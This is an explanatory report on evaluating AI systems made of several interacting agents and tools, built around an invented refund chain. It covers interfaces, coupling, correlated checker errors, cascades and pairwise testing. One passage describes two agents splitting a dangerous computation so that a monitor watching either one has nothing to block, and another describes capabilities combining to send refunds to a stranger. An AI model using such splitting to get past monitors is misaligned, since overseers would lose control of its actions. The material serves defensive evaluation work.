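# Evaluating AI systems built from several interacting components

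## What is a multi-component AI system, and what is an interface?

A multi-component AI system is software in which several parts, at least one of them built on an AI model, pass work to one another to complete a task. The model is usually a large language model, a program that is trained on large amounts of text and produces text in response to text. Developers combine it with parts such as databases it can search, filters that block unwanted output, and programs that move money, and often with other models that have their own instructions. Evaluating such a system involves measuring how the parts behave alone and together, and finding the part where a failure began.

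Companies already use such systems in customer service. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, announced one on 30 November 2026 (PYMNTS, *AWS Launches AI Agents That Predict Returns and Process Refunds*, 2026). According to Clubic's *Avec l'IA d'Amazon, le service client devinera votre problème avant votre appel*, its Resolutions function checks the customer's order, consults the company's rules, triggers the refund and sends the return label. A human steps in only when a case needs a decision, such as whether to approve a refund above the company's cap. iTnews' *Kogan taps AI agent to handle customer service* reports that the Australian online retailer Kogan has an agent that reads order records, verifies identities and handles returns, and that an earlier rule-based bot resolved about 6% of inquiries. OpenAI's *Richpanel helps companies automate 50% of support in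 30 days* (2026) describes a startup where one agent writes the procedures that a frontline support agent, a copilot and a quality-assurance agent then follow. Richpanel's chief executive counts about 300 deployments in six months, but this is the company's own figure, published by its supplier, OpenAI.

### Components, agents and traces

A component is a part of the system that someone can change or test separately, such as an agent, a tool, a memory store or a filter. An agent is a component in which a language model chooses actions in a loop, using what it observes. A tool is a component, such as a search engine or a payments program, that an agent calls to look something up or change something.

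*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) writes the agent's loop in symbols. At step *t* the agent has a history *h*ₜ, which starts with the task and grows with everything the agent does and sees. The model applies a decision function π to pick an action, *a*ₜ = π(*h*ₜ), which is a tool call with particular settings. The environment returns an observation *o*ₜ. The software appends both to the history, so *h*ₜ₊₁ is *h*ₜ followed by (*a*ₜ, *o*ₜ), and the loop starts again. If the history outgrows what the model can take in, the software cuts part of it. A mistake at step 2 therefore remains in the input to every later step unless the software cuts it.

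The harness is the software around a model that supplies its prompts, tools, memory and control loop. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, points out in *Demystifying evals for AI agents* that anyone who evaluates "an agent" evaluates the harness and model together. (The guide uses a separate term, "evaluation harness", for the infrastructure that runs and grades tests.) A run is one execution of the whole system on one task. A trace records the run's messages, tool calls, results and, if the developers chose to log them, each component's inputs. A trace can differ from what happened. In Anthropic's example, a flight-booking agent may end its transcript by saying the flight is booked, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database.

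The components someone lists for a system depend on their access to it, so two honest lists of the same system can differ. Neumann and Singh (2026), in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, give the example of a content-moderation service. A customer who sends it text and receives a verdict sees one component, while its maker sees a model, filters that process the model's output, queues for human review and layers of customisation. The customer can test the service only as a whole, so a fault in one of its filters looks to them like a fault in the service.

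### The refund system

This report uses an invented example throughout. An online shop handles refund requests with four agents that work in sequence. A customer writes that a $40 kettle arrived cracked.

1. The intake agent reads the message, finds the order and fills in a form with the order number, item, amount paid, delivery date and reason for the request.
2. The policy-lookup agent searches the shop's refund rules and writes a short summary of those that apply: damaged goods qualify for a full refund within 30 days of delivery. It sends the summary on with the form.
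3. The decision agent reads both, then approves the refund, refuses it or offers part of it, and gives an amount and a reason.
4. The checking agent compares the decision with the form and the summary. If it finds a fault, it returns the case to the decision agent with an objection, and the decision agent decides again. If it finds none, it calls the payments tool, which transfers the money.

The system has five components, counting the payments tool. Work passes between them at five points: three handoffs forward, one return path from the checking agent to the decision agent, and one tool call. The decision agent may act once or several times because of the return path, so two runs on the same request can differ in length.

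### Interfaces and their assumptions

Each of those five points is an interface, which consists of the place where one component passes data, instructions or control to another and the assumptions each side makes about the exchange. Some of these assumptions are written in a specification that software can check, while others are unwritten, and sometimes no developer is aware of them. A handoff is the transfer of a task from one agent to another across an interface.

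**Typed data** consists of named fields, each with a fixed type, like the intake agent's form. Its designers assume that the next component interprets the fields as they do, and the next component's designers assume that every field is present and correct. A schema, the formal description of the fields, may specify that the amount is a number but not whether it includes postage, so a form that gets this wrong still passes the check. Some schemas are not enforced at all. OpenAI's *Handoffs*, a guide to the company's toolkit for building agents, shows an agent that attaches two fields when it transfers a case to a refund agent: a reason ("duplicate_charge") and a priority ("high"). If the developer defines the fields with Zod, a library for validating data, the toolkit checks them before the developer's own handoff code uses them. A plain JSON Schema, a common format for such descriptions,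 can describe the same fields, but it only shows the model the expected form, so a malformed message can get through.

**Natural-language handoffs** pass a task between agents in prose, as the policy-lookup agent's summary does. In OpenAI's toolkit, the receiving agent gets the entire conversation by default, but developers can install a filter that removes parts of it. The sender relies on the receiver to find the sentence that matters, and the receiver relies on the sender to include everything important. Developers can state these expectations in the prompts, but a schema can't verify that a summary mentions the one exception that applies to kettles.

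Even less is visible when agents from different companies hand work to each other. The Agent2Agent protocol is an open standard for agents from different makers, and an early version from Google already let agents cooperate without access to each other's internal state, memory or tools. The Agentic AI Foundation explains that the protocol standardises a card describing the agent, a task with its states, messages, and the artifacts the task produces. Each agent's model and plan stay hidden from the other.

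**Tool calls** ask a program to do something. The checking agent sends the payments tool an order number and an amount. The tool's makers assume that whoever calls it has the authority to do so, and the agent's makers assume that a success message means one payment. The Model Context Protocol (2026), an open standard for connecting models to tools, is designed for tools that the model itself discovers and invokes. Its specification details the form of the exchange, including errors. Under a revision of the Model Context Protocol (2025), tools report invalid input as a tool error so that the model can correct itself, but only a test can show whether the model will read the error and repair the call sensibly. Differences between versions can also cause problems. A proposal to widen the kinds of data a tool may return under the Model Context Protocol warns that older calling programs may reject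 the new forms, and requires tools that use them to send a text copy as well.

**Shared memory** lets one component write to a common store that another reads later. In its work on a coding system with a planner, a generator and an evaluator, Anthropic used structured documents to carry context from one session to the next. The refund agents could share a case file in the same way. An agent that reads the file assumes that its entries are current and that no other component has overwritten them. The developers may have specified the file's format but not how long an entry stays valid.

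**Human approval** makes a person part of the chain. The shop could require a member of staff to approve refunds above $100, much as AWS's customers can set a cap. The Model Context Protocol recommends, but does not require, that a human always be able to deny a tool call. The cap is written down, but often no one writes down what the approver should look at or whether the on-screen summary contains enough information to judge the case. The designers rely on the approver to examine the case, while the approver may rely on the agents to have already examined it.

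Engineers who build machines have long recorded these details in an interface control document. For a temperature sensor, it can specify the temperature range, how temperatures are coded into bits, the communication protocol, the voltages and the connector pins. Shadab and Salado (2020), in *Towards an Interface Description Template for Reusing AI-enabled Systems*, proposed additions for components that contain AI: how the component copes when new data no longer resemble the old, how sensitive it is to change, what rules govern its contact with humans, and how its makers verified it. They had physical machines in mind and presented the template as work in progress, so it does not show that fuller documents prevent failures. But their reason for proposing it also applies to language-model agents. A conventional component often signals that it has malfunctioned, whereas an AI component may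 keep running and produce wrong outputs. For example, if the payments tool breaks, the checking agent receives an error message, but if the policy-lookup agent finds the wrong rule, the decision agent receives a fluent summary of that rule.

### Coupling

Coupling is the degree to which a change or error in one component alters the behaviour of another. The checking agent and the payments tool are loosely coupled, because the shop can switch payments providers without affecting the agent's behaviour as long as the new tool accepts the same fields with the same meanings. The policy-lookup agent and the decision agent are tightly coupled. If a new version of the policy-lookup agent writes "normally refundable" where the old one wrote "refundable", the decision agent may approve different requests, even though it hasn't been modified.

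Neumann and Singh, borrowing from earlier work on AI supply chains, compare a system's components to ingredients in a salad or a blended soup. The ingredients of a salad are easy to pick out, but in a soup it may be impossible to identify the one that tastes off, and the fault may lie in the combination. Real systems contain both sorts of connection. Loose coupling holds only for changes that respect the assumptions at the interface. For example, if the new payments tool counts in cents, an unchanged request for "40" sends the customer forty cents.

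### Architectures

The architecture defines which components communicate, in what order, and which direct the others. An orchestrator is an agent that assigns work to other agents and combines their results. Kim and colleagues compare one single-agent architecture with four multi-agent ones. The right-hand column below applies each architecture to the cracked kettle example.

| Arrangement | Who communicates with whom | The same refund |
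|---|---|---|
| Single agent | No other agent; one model loop does everything, with tools if needed | One agent reads the message, looks up the rule, decides and calls the payments tool |
| Independent | Each agent reports to an aggregator; the agents exchange nothing | Three agents assess the claim separately, and the aggregator joins their answers |
| Centralized | An orchestrator communicates with each agent; the others do not communicate directly | The orchestrator asks one agent for the order details and another for the rule, reviews both and decides |
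| Decentralized | Every agent communicates with every other | Three agents debate the claim over several rounds until they agree |
| Hybrid | An orchestrator communicates with each agent, and some agents also exchange messages directly | As in the centralized version, but the agent with the rule can ask the other for the delivery date |

An agent that criticises its own draft still counts as a single agent because it makes all its decisions in one loop. In the independent arrangement, the aggregator only joins the agents' answers together. Kim and colleagues kept it from comparing them so that any gain would come from parallel work alone. Multi-agent arrangements make more model calls. If each agent takes up to 10 turns, a single agent makes about 10 calls, and three independent agents make about 30, plus one to combine the answers. Three agents working for two rounds in a centralized or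 decentralized arrangement make about 60, not counting the calls that direct or combine their work.

The refund system matches none of the five arrangements. It is a chain with one loop, and it has no orchestrator and no general discussion. Kim and colleagues chose their arrangements to separate the effect of central control from that of direct exchange, not to cover every design. Their measurements, which show gains on some tasks and losses on others, therefore do not transfer directly to a chain.

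Designers also have to decide which agent has control after one calls another. OpenAI's *Orchestration and handoffs* distinguishes between a handoff, in which a specialist agent takes over the reply to the user, and using an agent as a tool, in which a manager agent calls the specialist for a limited job but stays responsible for the reply. OpenAI advises developers to start with one agent where they can, because splitting the work among more agents adds prompts, traces and approval points without necessarily improving the results.

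### Evaluation, testing and audit

An evaluation is any measurement of how a component or system behaves. For example, the shop might run 200 old requests through the refund system and record the share it approves. A test is an evaluation with a passing condition fixed in advance, such as that the kettle case must end in exactly one refund of $40. Usage varies, and Anthropic calls this an "eval". An audit is a systematic examination of a system against stated requirements, with evidence that others can check. An auditor of the refund system would start from the shop's written rules, sample past cases, compare their traces with bank records, and document the findings so that someone else could repeat the comparison. Audits use tests but also cover matters that can't be learned from a test run, such as who approved a change to the rules.

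A component-level evaluation tests one part with inputs that the evaluator supplies. For the policy-lookup agent, these could be 50 forms for which a person has already marked the right rule. An end-to-end evaluation gives the whole system a task and grades the final result. Anthropic's illustrative test of a refund agent grades both the end state and some of the steps. It checks that the ticket is resolved and the refund processed, and that the agent verified the customer's identity, refunded no more than 100, sent a confirmation and finished within ten turns. A second model grades, among other things, whether the agent's answer was based on the policy it had retrieved.

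The steps matter because a correct result can hide a faulty component. If the decision agent awards $400 for the kettle and the checking agent sends the case back, the customer receives $40 and the end-to-end test passes, but a component-level test of the decision agent on the same case fails. Neumann and Singh find that current audits mostly examine models in isolation or treat finished applications as black boxes, and so largely overlook how the components in between interact.

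## Why do good results for each component not guarantee a good system?

An evaluator may test every component of a system and find that each works 95% of the time. The simplest estimate of how often the whole system works treats a run as a series of steps that must all succeed. If each step succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, all *n* steps succeed with probability *p*ⁿ. Four refund agents working in sequence, each correct 95% of the time, would handle about 81% of requests correctly (0.95⁴). A task with 20 such steps would succeed only about 36% of the time (0.95²⁰), and developers would have to raise each step's success rate to about 99.7% for the whole task to succeed 95% of the time.

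This estimate is too pessimistic for systems that recover from mistakes. If checks repair 80% of the failures at each step, the failure rate per step falls from 5% to 1%, and all 20 steps succeed about 82% of the time. Some mistakes also do no harm. For example, an intake form that gives the delivery date one day late changes nothing if the kettle arrived last week. But a check can turn a right answer into a wrong one. If the checking agent objects to 5% of correct decisions, and the decision agent switches to a wrong answer in a fifth of those cases, almost 1% of all requests go wrong because of the check.

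Assuming that steps fail independently can make the estimate too high or too low. Suppose 20 steps each fail on 5% of requests. If they all fail on the same hard requests, the system succeeds 95% of the time. If no two fail on the same request, every request hits a failure (20 × 5% = 100%) and the system never succeeds. For the four refund agents, the range is narrower, from 80% to 95%.

### Errors that checkers share

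A chain of steps succeeds more often when the steps tend to fail on the same requests, because fewer requests then contain a failure. Checkers, however, catch fewer errors together when they tend to miss the same ones. Three checkers that each miss 10% of errors together miss only 0.1% if they are independent (0.1³), but 10% if they all miss the same errors. If none of the three can detect a certain 2% of errors, and they miss the others independently, together they miss about 2.1%, roughly twenty times the independent figure. Adding a fourth checker that can't detect that 2% either would barely reduce the total.

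Models make many of the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions on Stanford's HELM leaderboard. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, against 33% if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong options. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models, they agreed 42% of the time, against 13% for random choice. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did more accurate models, even after the researchers accounted for company and other shared features. Using a checker from a different company therefore helps less than one might expect.

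The same researchers also used one model's answers as the key for grading the others. Each judge overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it had made the same mistake. A checking agent that calculates the refund itself and compares the results has the same weakness.

Random choice is a weak baseline, however, because a tempting wrong option can attract models that have nothing else in common. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses a stricter baseline for each pair of models, one that accounts for how often the remaining models' wrong answers coincide on the same question. Its measure also counts cases where only one of the two models is wrong, so it reflects how often they fail together. The 60% from HELM covers only cases where both models have failed, so it can't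 be used directly in the three-checker calculation.

Majority voting has the same problem. On questions about Colombian law, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that the models that failed on an item chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the items. The weaker models probably account for some of that gap, because their votes count as much as the best model's.

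For numerical judgements, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The typical correlation among human forecasters is 0.1 to 0.3. If three forecasters have errors of equal variance and a correlation of ρ between each pair, averaging their forecasts leaves (1 + 2ρ)/3 of a single forecaster's error variance. That is a third when the errors are independent, but about 85% when the correlation is 0.77. GPT-4o is now an old model, and none of these studies measured agents that check each other's refunds. The studies are a reason to measure how much errors overlap in a particular system, but their figures can't replace that measurement.

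A checker can also miss an error because it uses the same input as the component it checks. The refund system's checking agent works from the same form and policy summary as the decision agent. If the summary leaves out an exception for kettles, the decision will match the summary, and the checking agent will find nothing wrong, even if it is built on an unrelated model. The checking agent needs its own access to the refund rules to catch this mistake.

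### Inputs that differ from the test

Evaluators usually test a component on clean cases, but in the system it receives whatever the previous component produces. Suppose the shop tests the decision agent on 200 old requests, with policy summaries that the staff wrote, and the agent decides 97% correctly. In operation, the policy-lookup agent writes the summaries instead. The invented figures below show what might happen.

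| Summary that the decision agent receives | Share of requests | Correct decisions after such a summary | Contribution to the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 90% | 97% | 87.3% |
| Visible gap ("no rule found for kettles") | 8% | 75% | 6.0% |
| Fluent account of the wrong rule | 2% | 10% | 0.2% |
| All summaries | 100% | | 93.5% |

The decision agent is the same as in the test, but it now decides 93.5% of requests correctly. Multiplying the two test results (0.90 × 0.97) gives 87%, which is too low because when the agent notices a gap, it often still decides correctly by using a general rule in its own prompt.

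Now the developers install a new policy-lookup agent that writes a correct summary for 94% of requests. The other 6% of its summaries fluently describe the wrong rule, with no visible gap. The system then gets 91.8% of requests right (0.94 × 97% + 0.06 × 10%). The system has become worse even though one component improved by four percentage points and the other did not change.

### Cascades

Neumann and Singh use the word *cascade* for the process by which components affect one another through a series of inputs and outputs. Each component may add information, remove it or change a model's instructions, and the next component works with the altered version. Their example is a company's mental-health chatbot. An employee writes that they feel overwhelmed, and a database retrieves their recent messages about deadlines and late nights. An outside service classifies the combined text as a crisis,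 and the system responds with an intervention plan and a formal report. The system has turned a remark about a stressful day into a workplace case, even though each component may have done what its makers intended.

A stakeholder cascade concerns the people who control the components. The shop writes the refund rules, but another company may run the search tool and a third may supply the model. If the search company changes its ranking the same week the model company releases an update, each company can test its own part and find nothing wrong while refund decisions get worse.

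Neumann and Singh name three properties that make cascades hard to audit. Their comparison with a blended soup illustrates *non-modularity*, and feedback loops, such as the return path from the checking agent to the decision agent, add to it. *Opacity* means that each party has a limited view of the others' components. Publishing a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, does little to reduce opacity, because the software around the model can remain hidden. *Dynamism* means that the system's components can change while it runs. For example, an agent that searches for a suitable tool during each task may use a combination of components that no one has tested. Their paper presents concepts and reviews existing audits but includes no experiment, so it can't be used to estimate how often cascades cause harm.

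Software engineers encountered this problem long before language models. *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution* (2026) connects it to two older lines of research, on architectural mismatch and feature interaction. Both concern parts that are valid on their own but behave incompatibly when combined.

### Whether two test results form a chain

Sound tests of every component can still mislead about the whole system. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, calls this the non-composition principle: good evidence for each of two inferences does not amount to good evidence for the two in sequence. He writes about benchmark studies and their use in practice, but the principle also applies to component tests, because each test is a study and the conclusion that the system works depends on combining several of them.

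Reynolds asks five questions about whether two studies can be connected, covering the object, population, conditions, outcome and period. He then asks two more about whether the evidence still holds when the studies are connected. The table applies all seven questions to a test of the policy-lookup agent on 50 forms and the test of the decision agent on 200 requests.

| Question | Answer for the two refund tests |
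|---|---|
| Is the object the same? | No. The decision agent's test used summaries by the staff, so it contained nothing that the policy-lookup agent wrote. |
| Do the cases come from the same population? | No. The 50 forms all concern damaged goods, while the 200 requests include late deliveries and unwanted gifts. |
| Do the conditions match? | Only in part. The policy-lookup agent searched a short extract of the rules, and the staff used the full text. |
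| Does one test measure the outcome that the other needs? | No. The first test records whether the agent found the right rule, but the decision agent needs a summary that also states its exceptions. |
| Do both cover the same period and version? | No. The shop changed its rules between the two tests. |
| Are the assumptions compatible, and does anything that affects later success vary with the earlier result? | Yes, it varies. The decision agent copes with visible gaps far better than with fluent errors. |
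| Does the combined estimate include shared errors and uncertainty? | Not yet. Both agents run on the same model, and a result from 50 forms has a wide margin of error. |

Reynolds uses the term *spurious adjacency* for studies of different components that leave a gap between them. In his hypothetical example, a model answers 90% of legal questions correctly from materials it is given, and lawyers catch 99% of the invented citations in drafts from a research tool. Neither result measures how often the tool misses a decisive case. If it does so in 20% of requests and the lawyers don't search for themselves, a fifth of the final memos are defective, even though both results are still true. He sees a similar problem in the market for legal-research tools, where vendors claimed that their tools were free of hallucinations because of how they were built. An evaluation by Magesh and colleagues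 (2025) later found hallucinations in more than 17% of queries for two of the tools.

*Transmission failure* is harder to notice, because the component results can be combined into a prediction for the whole system. Suppose the shop runs the old and new policy-lookup agents on the same 1,000 requests, with the figures from the previous example. The old agent produces 100 faulty summaries, and the decision agent still decides 62 of those cases correctly. The new one produces 60, and the decision agent decides 6 of those correctly. An evaluator who pools the results finds that the decision agent is right in 68 of 160 cases with faulty summaries, or 42.5%. Using this rate and each version's share of correct summaries, the evaluator predicts that the system will be right about 92% of the time with the old agent and 94% with the new one, and so recommends the new one. But the system is actually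 right 93.5% of the time with the old agent and 91.8% with the new one.

Reynolds's formula shows where the error enters. Let *V* be the version of the policy-lookup agent, *S* the kind of summary and *R* a correct decision:

P(*R* | *V*) = Σₛ P(*R* | *S* = *s*, *V*) · P(*S* = *s* | *V*)

The evaluator replaced P(*R* | *S*, *V*) with P(*R* | *S*), the rate for that kind of summary whichever version wrote it. This is safe if knowing the version doesn't help predict the decision once we know the kind of summary, a condition called conditional independence. In this example, the condition fails when summaries are classed only as correct or faulty, but it holds when the evaluator also separates faulty summaries with visible gaps from those with fluent errors, and the prediction is then correct. Reynolds accepts such a refinement as a repair, but someone has to know which distinction matters and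 must have kept the individual results, so a report that gives only the average can't be repaired afterwards.

### Formal results on safety

Mathematicians proved in two 2026 papers that a system can be unsafe even when each agent in it is provably safe. Both proofs rely on small counterexamples, so they don't show how often this happens in practice.

In *Safety is Non-Compositional*, Spera (2026) describes a system by its capabilities and by rules under which several capabilities together produce another. A set of capabilities is safe if applying the rules repeatedly never produces anything forbidden. Suppose one refund agent can change the account that receives a refund, and another can release payments but only to the account on file. Neither can send money to a stranger on its own, but together they can. This is possible because the rule involved needs both capabilities at once. If every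 rule needed only one capability, combining two safe sets would always produce a safe set.

Spera also proves that removing capabilities from a safe set always leaves it safe, and that a group of agents is unsafe exactly when its pooled capabilities include one of the minimal unsafe sets. Once someone has listed those sets, checking a new group is quick, although compiling the list can be very hard. The results assume that someone knows every capability and rule, and that an agent never loses a capability it has gained. Spera works at Minerva CQ, reports a provisional patent on the method, and acknowledges that the underlying mathematics is not new. The model leaves out ordinary mistakes, such as a $400 refund for a $40 kettle, which uses only capabilities that the refund system must have.

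Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, define an agent as safe in isolation if it never asks to run a dangerous program when it works alone. They construct a family of senders and receivers, each with a number. A sender transmits its number, and a receiver runs the dangerous program only if it receives its own number. Each agent is safe alone, but a sender and a receiver with the same number are unsafe together. So no list of approved agents can permit every safe pair and exclude every unsafe one. Sender 1 is safe with receiver 2, and sender 2 is safe with receiver 1, so all four agents would have to be on the list, but the list would then also permit sender 1 with receiver 1.

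This is an extreme case of a component receiving inputs that its test did not include. The receiver passes its test only because nobody sends it a message during the test, and a test that tried every possible message would expose the problem. Franco and Gershenson also construct a system whose danger such a test would miss. One agent performs part of a dangerous computation and sends the result to a second agent, which completes it. Neither agent requests the dangerous program, whatever it receives, so a monitor that sees only one agent has nothing to block.

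They also show that, with finite limits on memory, values and running time, a procedure can decide whether a whole system is safe by simulating it until its joint state repeats. This can take too much computation, because *n* agents with *N* possible states each have up to *N*ⁿ joint states. Four agents with 1,000 states each have up to a trillion. The proofs concern idealised agents without randomness and a fixed set of dangerous programs, and they do not establish how likely an unsafe combination is among the agents that people actually build.

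### When component results do support a conclusion

Component tests remain useful despite these arguments. They take less computation, since the shop can run the policy-lookup agent on 50 forms without running the other three agents, and they can include an exception that comes up once in a thousand requests. They also expose faults that a later component corrects, like the $400 award for the kettle. A bad result can also rule a system out. If no decision can be correct without the right rule, and the policy-lookup agent finds that rule for only 80% of the requests it receives, improving the other agents cannot raise the system's accuracy above 80%. Neumann and Singh want audits of cascades to complement audits of models, not replace them.

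A conclusion about the whole system needs evidence about the joins as well. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) sets out four conditions for combining two agents, each with a contract that states what it requires and what it guarantees. For the policy-lookup and decision agents, they amount to the following:

- The summary has a form that the decision agent accepts.
- The policy-lookup agent's guarantees, together with whatever the handoff itself preserves, cover everything the decision agent requires.
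- The policy-lookup agent may do nothing that the decision agent's rules prohibit.
- If the policy-lookup agent recovers from an error, its output still meets the decision agent's requirements.

These conditions are enough if both agents always satisfy their contracts. If they do so only most of the time, multiplying their success rates also requires assuming that, given a valid handoff, whether the second agent satisfies its contract doesn't depend on whether the first did. The paper aims to certify chains without that assumption.

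A cautious evaluator can also avoid it by adding the failure rates. If four agents each fail on at most 0.5% of requests in the running system, at least 98% of runs contain no failure, however the failures overlap. The rates must be measured on the inputs the agents actually receive, and a run with no failure at any step must always produce a correct refund. The rates also go out of date. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) argues that such guarantees are meaningful only while the contracts stay stable in use, and proposes contracts that weaken in proportion when an assumption fails slightly. Its framework covers single agents, and it notes that for several agents on shared infrastructure, the calculation would have to include the correlation between their failures.

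The shop can also test the complete system on a sample of its own requests. Reynolds calls this *replacement* because direct evidence about the final result replaces the chain of inferences. The test supports a claim about that configuration and that kind of request, but it doesn't show that the component results would have predicted the final result.

Extending a result from one component to the whole system is easiest to justify when that component can enforce the property by itself. If the payments tool rejects any payment above $100, and the four agents have no other way to spend money, no single payment will exceed $100 whatever the agents do. But this limit doesn't prevent other errors, such as an agent calling the tool twice and paying $80 for a $40 kettle.

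## How do the number of interfaces and the tightness of coupling affect the amount of testing?

The number of interfaces in a system depends on how its agents are arranged. A chain of *n* agents has *n* − 1 interfaces, because each agent except the last passes work to the next. In a star, a separate orchestrator communicates with each of *n* agents, so there are *n* interfaces. If every agent communicates with every other, there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 interfaces, because each agent has *n* − 1 partners and each interface is shared by two agents.

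| Agents | Links in a chain | Links in a star | Links with full connection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 4 | 6 |
| 10 | 9 | 10 | 45 |
| 20 | 19 | 20 | 190 |

At 50 test cases per link, ten agents would need 450 cases in a chain and 2,250 with full connection.

Cao (2026) calculates in *Agentic Software* that *n* components can be connected in 2 to the power *n*(*n* − 1)/2 patterns if each possible link can be present or absent. That is 64 patterns for four components and about 35 trillion for ten. A team that has settled on an architecture only has to test one of these patterns, but the total matters when agents choose which components to connect to while they run.

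### Paths through the same links

Counting the links underestimates the amount of testing needed, because different runs can use the same links in different ways. An orchestrator that calls four agents once each can call them in 24 different orders.

Loops add more possibilities, even when they add only one link, such as the refund system's return path from the checking agent to the decision agent. Suppose the decision agent can approve a refund, refuse it or offer part of it, and the checking agent can return a case up to three times. A case that the checking agent accepts immediately has three possible histories. A case returned once has nine (3²), a case returned twice has 27, and a case returned three times has 81. The total is 120 histories, before counting different amounts and reasons.

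Runs that never exchange a message can still affect each other through shared memory. Suppose a customer submits a request for a $40 kettle refund twice, and both runs use the same case file. Each run checks the file for an earlier refund before it pays and records the payment. The two reads and two writes can happen in six orders. In two of them, one run finishes before the other starts, so the second run finds the first refund in the file. In the other four, both runs read the file before either writes to it, and the customer receives $80. A test that sends one request at a time never produces those four orders.

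Coupling determines whether the number of tests is the sum or the product of the number of versions of each component. Suppose a refund system has four agents, each with three versions. If no agent's behaviour depends on which versions of the others are in use, 12 component tests are enough (4 × 3). If any combination might behave differently, there are 81 systems to test (3⁴).

### Covering every pair of versions

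Testing all 81 configurations 30 times each takes 2,430 runs, and 30 may be too few when behaviour varies between runs. Nine configurations are enough to include every pair of versions from different agents, and they take only 270 runs. The numbers in this table are the versions of each agent.

| Configuration | Intake | Policy lookup | Decision | Checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
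| 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 4 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 5 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| 6 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| 7 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 8 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 9 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

For any two agents, the table contains all nine pairs of versions. For example, configuration 2 pairs version 2 of the policy-lookup agent with version 3 of the checking agent. Covering all nine pairs takes at least nine configurations, because each configuration contains only one pair of versions for any two agents.

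Such a table is called a covering array. A λ-wise covering array includes every combination of values for any λ factors, so this one is 2-wise, or pairwise. The factors can have different numbers of values. *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2026) gives an example with four factors, two with three values each and two with two values each. These have 36 possible combinations, and the array has nine tests.

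The more factors a system has, the more tests can be avoided by covering only small combinations of their values. *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo, 2004) gives the example of a device with 20 inputs that can each take ten values. The device has 10²⁰ possible settings, but one tool covers every pair of values in 180 tests. Covering every combination of four values might take 20,000 tests.

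Pairwise coverage can miss faults that appear only when three particular versions run together. The four refund agents have 108 combinations of three versions (27 for each of the four ways to choose three agents), and the nine configurations contain only 36 of them. Covering all 108 takes 27 configurations, or 810 runs.

A covering array can also reveal a fault without showing its cause. If only configuration 6 does badly, any of its six pairs could be responsible, because none of them appears in another configuration. *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?* (2026) describes a related limit called aliasing. The study tested five changes to small language models in 16 of the 32 possible combinations, which halved the number of configurations but left some effects indistinguishable. To find the cause in the refund system, testers could replace one agent at a time in configuration 6 and see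 which replacement removes the fault.

### How many factors combine in a fault

Pairwise testing is efficient if most faults involve only one or two factors, and there is evidence that this is true of ordinary software. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo analysed 329 error reports from a large NASA data system and compared them with earlier studies. Testing all pairs of settings would have exposed 97% of the flaws in the 109 medical-device recalls that were described in enough detail, and the most complex flaw took four conditions to trigger. In early versions of the Mozilla browser and the Apache web server, one or two conditions triggered more than 70% of failures, and no failure took more than six.

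The results were weaker for planning software on a NASA spacecraft. Testing all pairs of inputs found more than 80% of the bugs that affected whether the software could find a correct plan, but only about half of the bugs in its engine and interfaces.

*Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, from the US standards institute NIST, describes an "interaction rule" that one or two factors cause most failures, and progressively fewer failures involve three or more. For strong assurance, NIST recommends covering combinations of four to six factors. According to NIST's *Combinatorial testing*, no one has found a failure involving more than six factors since the early studies. However, failure records contain only faults that someone found and described, and a fault that needs seven conditions would rarely occur, so it would be less likely to be recorded.

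The rule may not apply to agents. Kuhn and colleagues limit their argument to software whose behaviour doesn't depend on complex sequences of events and whose variables have a small set of discrete values. The refund system meets neither condition, because earlier steps remain in an agent's input and a customer can write anything. Testers can sort messages into classes, such as damaged goods, late deliveries and unwanted gifts, but this assumes that agents treat all messages in a class alike. A language model may respond differently to two wordings of the same complaint.

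*M³-Test* (Wan and Wang, 2026) tested pairwise arrays on four models that answer questions about images. It applied five kinds of damage to the images and five kinds of change to the questions, each at four strengths, which gives 400 combinations. On the two Qwen models, 26–29% of the questions that survived every separate change failed under at least one combination, even though fewer than 0.6% of the combined tests failed. In one case, a slight blur and a few garbled letters were harmless separately but together changed the answer from black to brown.

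The arrays had four factors, the two kinds of change and their two strengths, and covered every pair of values in 25 tests. The table shows the share of the vulnerable questions that different sets of 25 tests found on the Qwen models.

| How the 25 tests were chosen | Vulnerable questions found |
|---|---|
| At random | 43–44% |
| Pairwise covering array | 53–57% |
| Strongest changes first | 65–68% |
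| In an order learned from other models' failures | About 80% |

Covering pairs was better than random choice but worse than using knowledge of where failures tend to occur. Wan and Wang explain that the failures occur at particular combinations of all four factors, which an array that covers only pairs may miss. These models have at most 8 billion parameters and answer single questions, so the percentages don't transfer to agents that pass work to one another.

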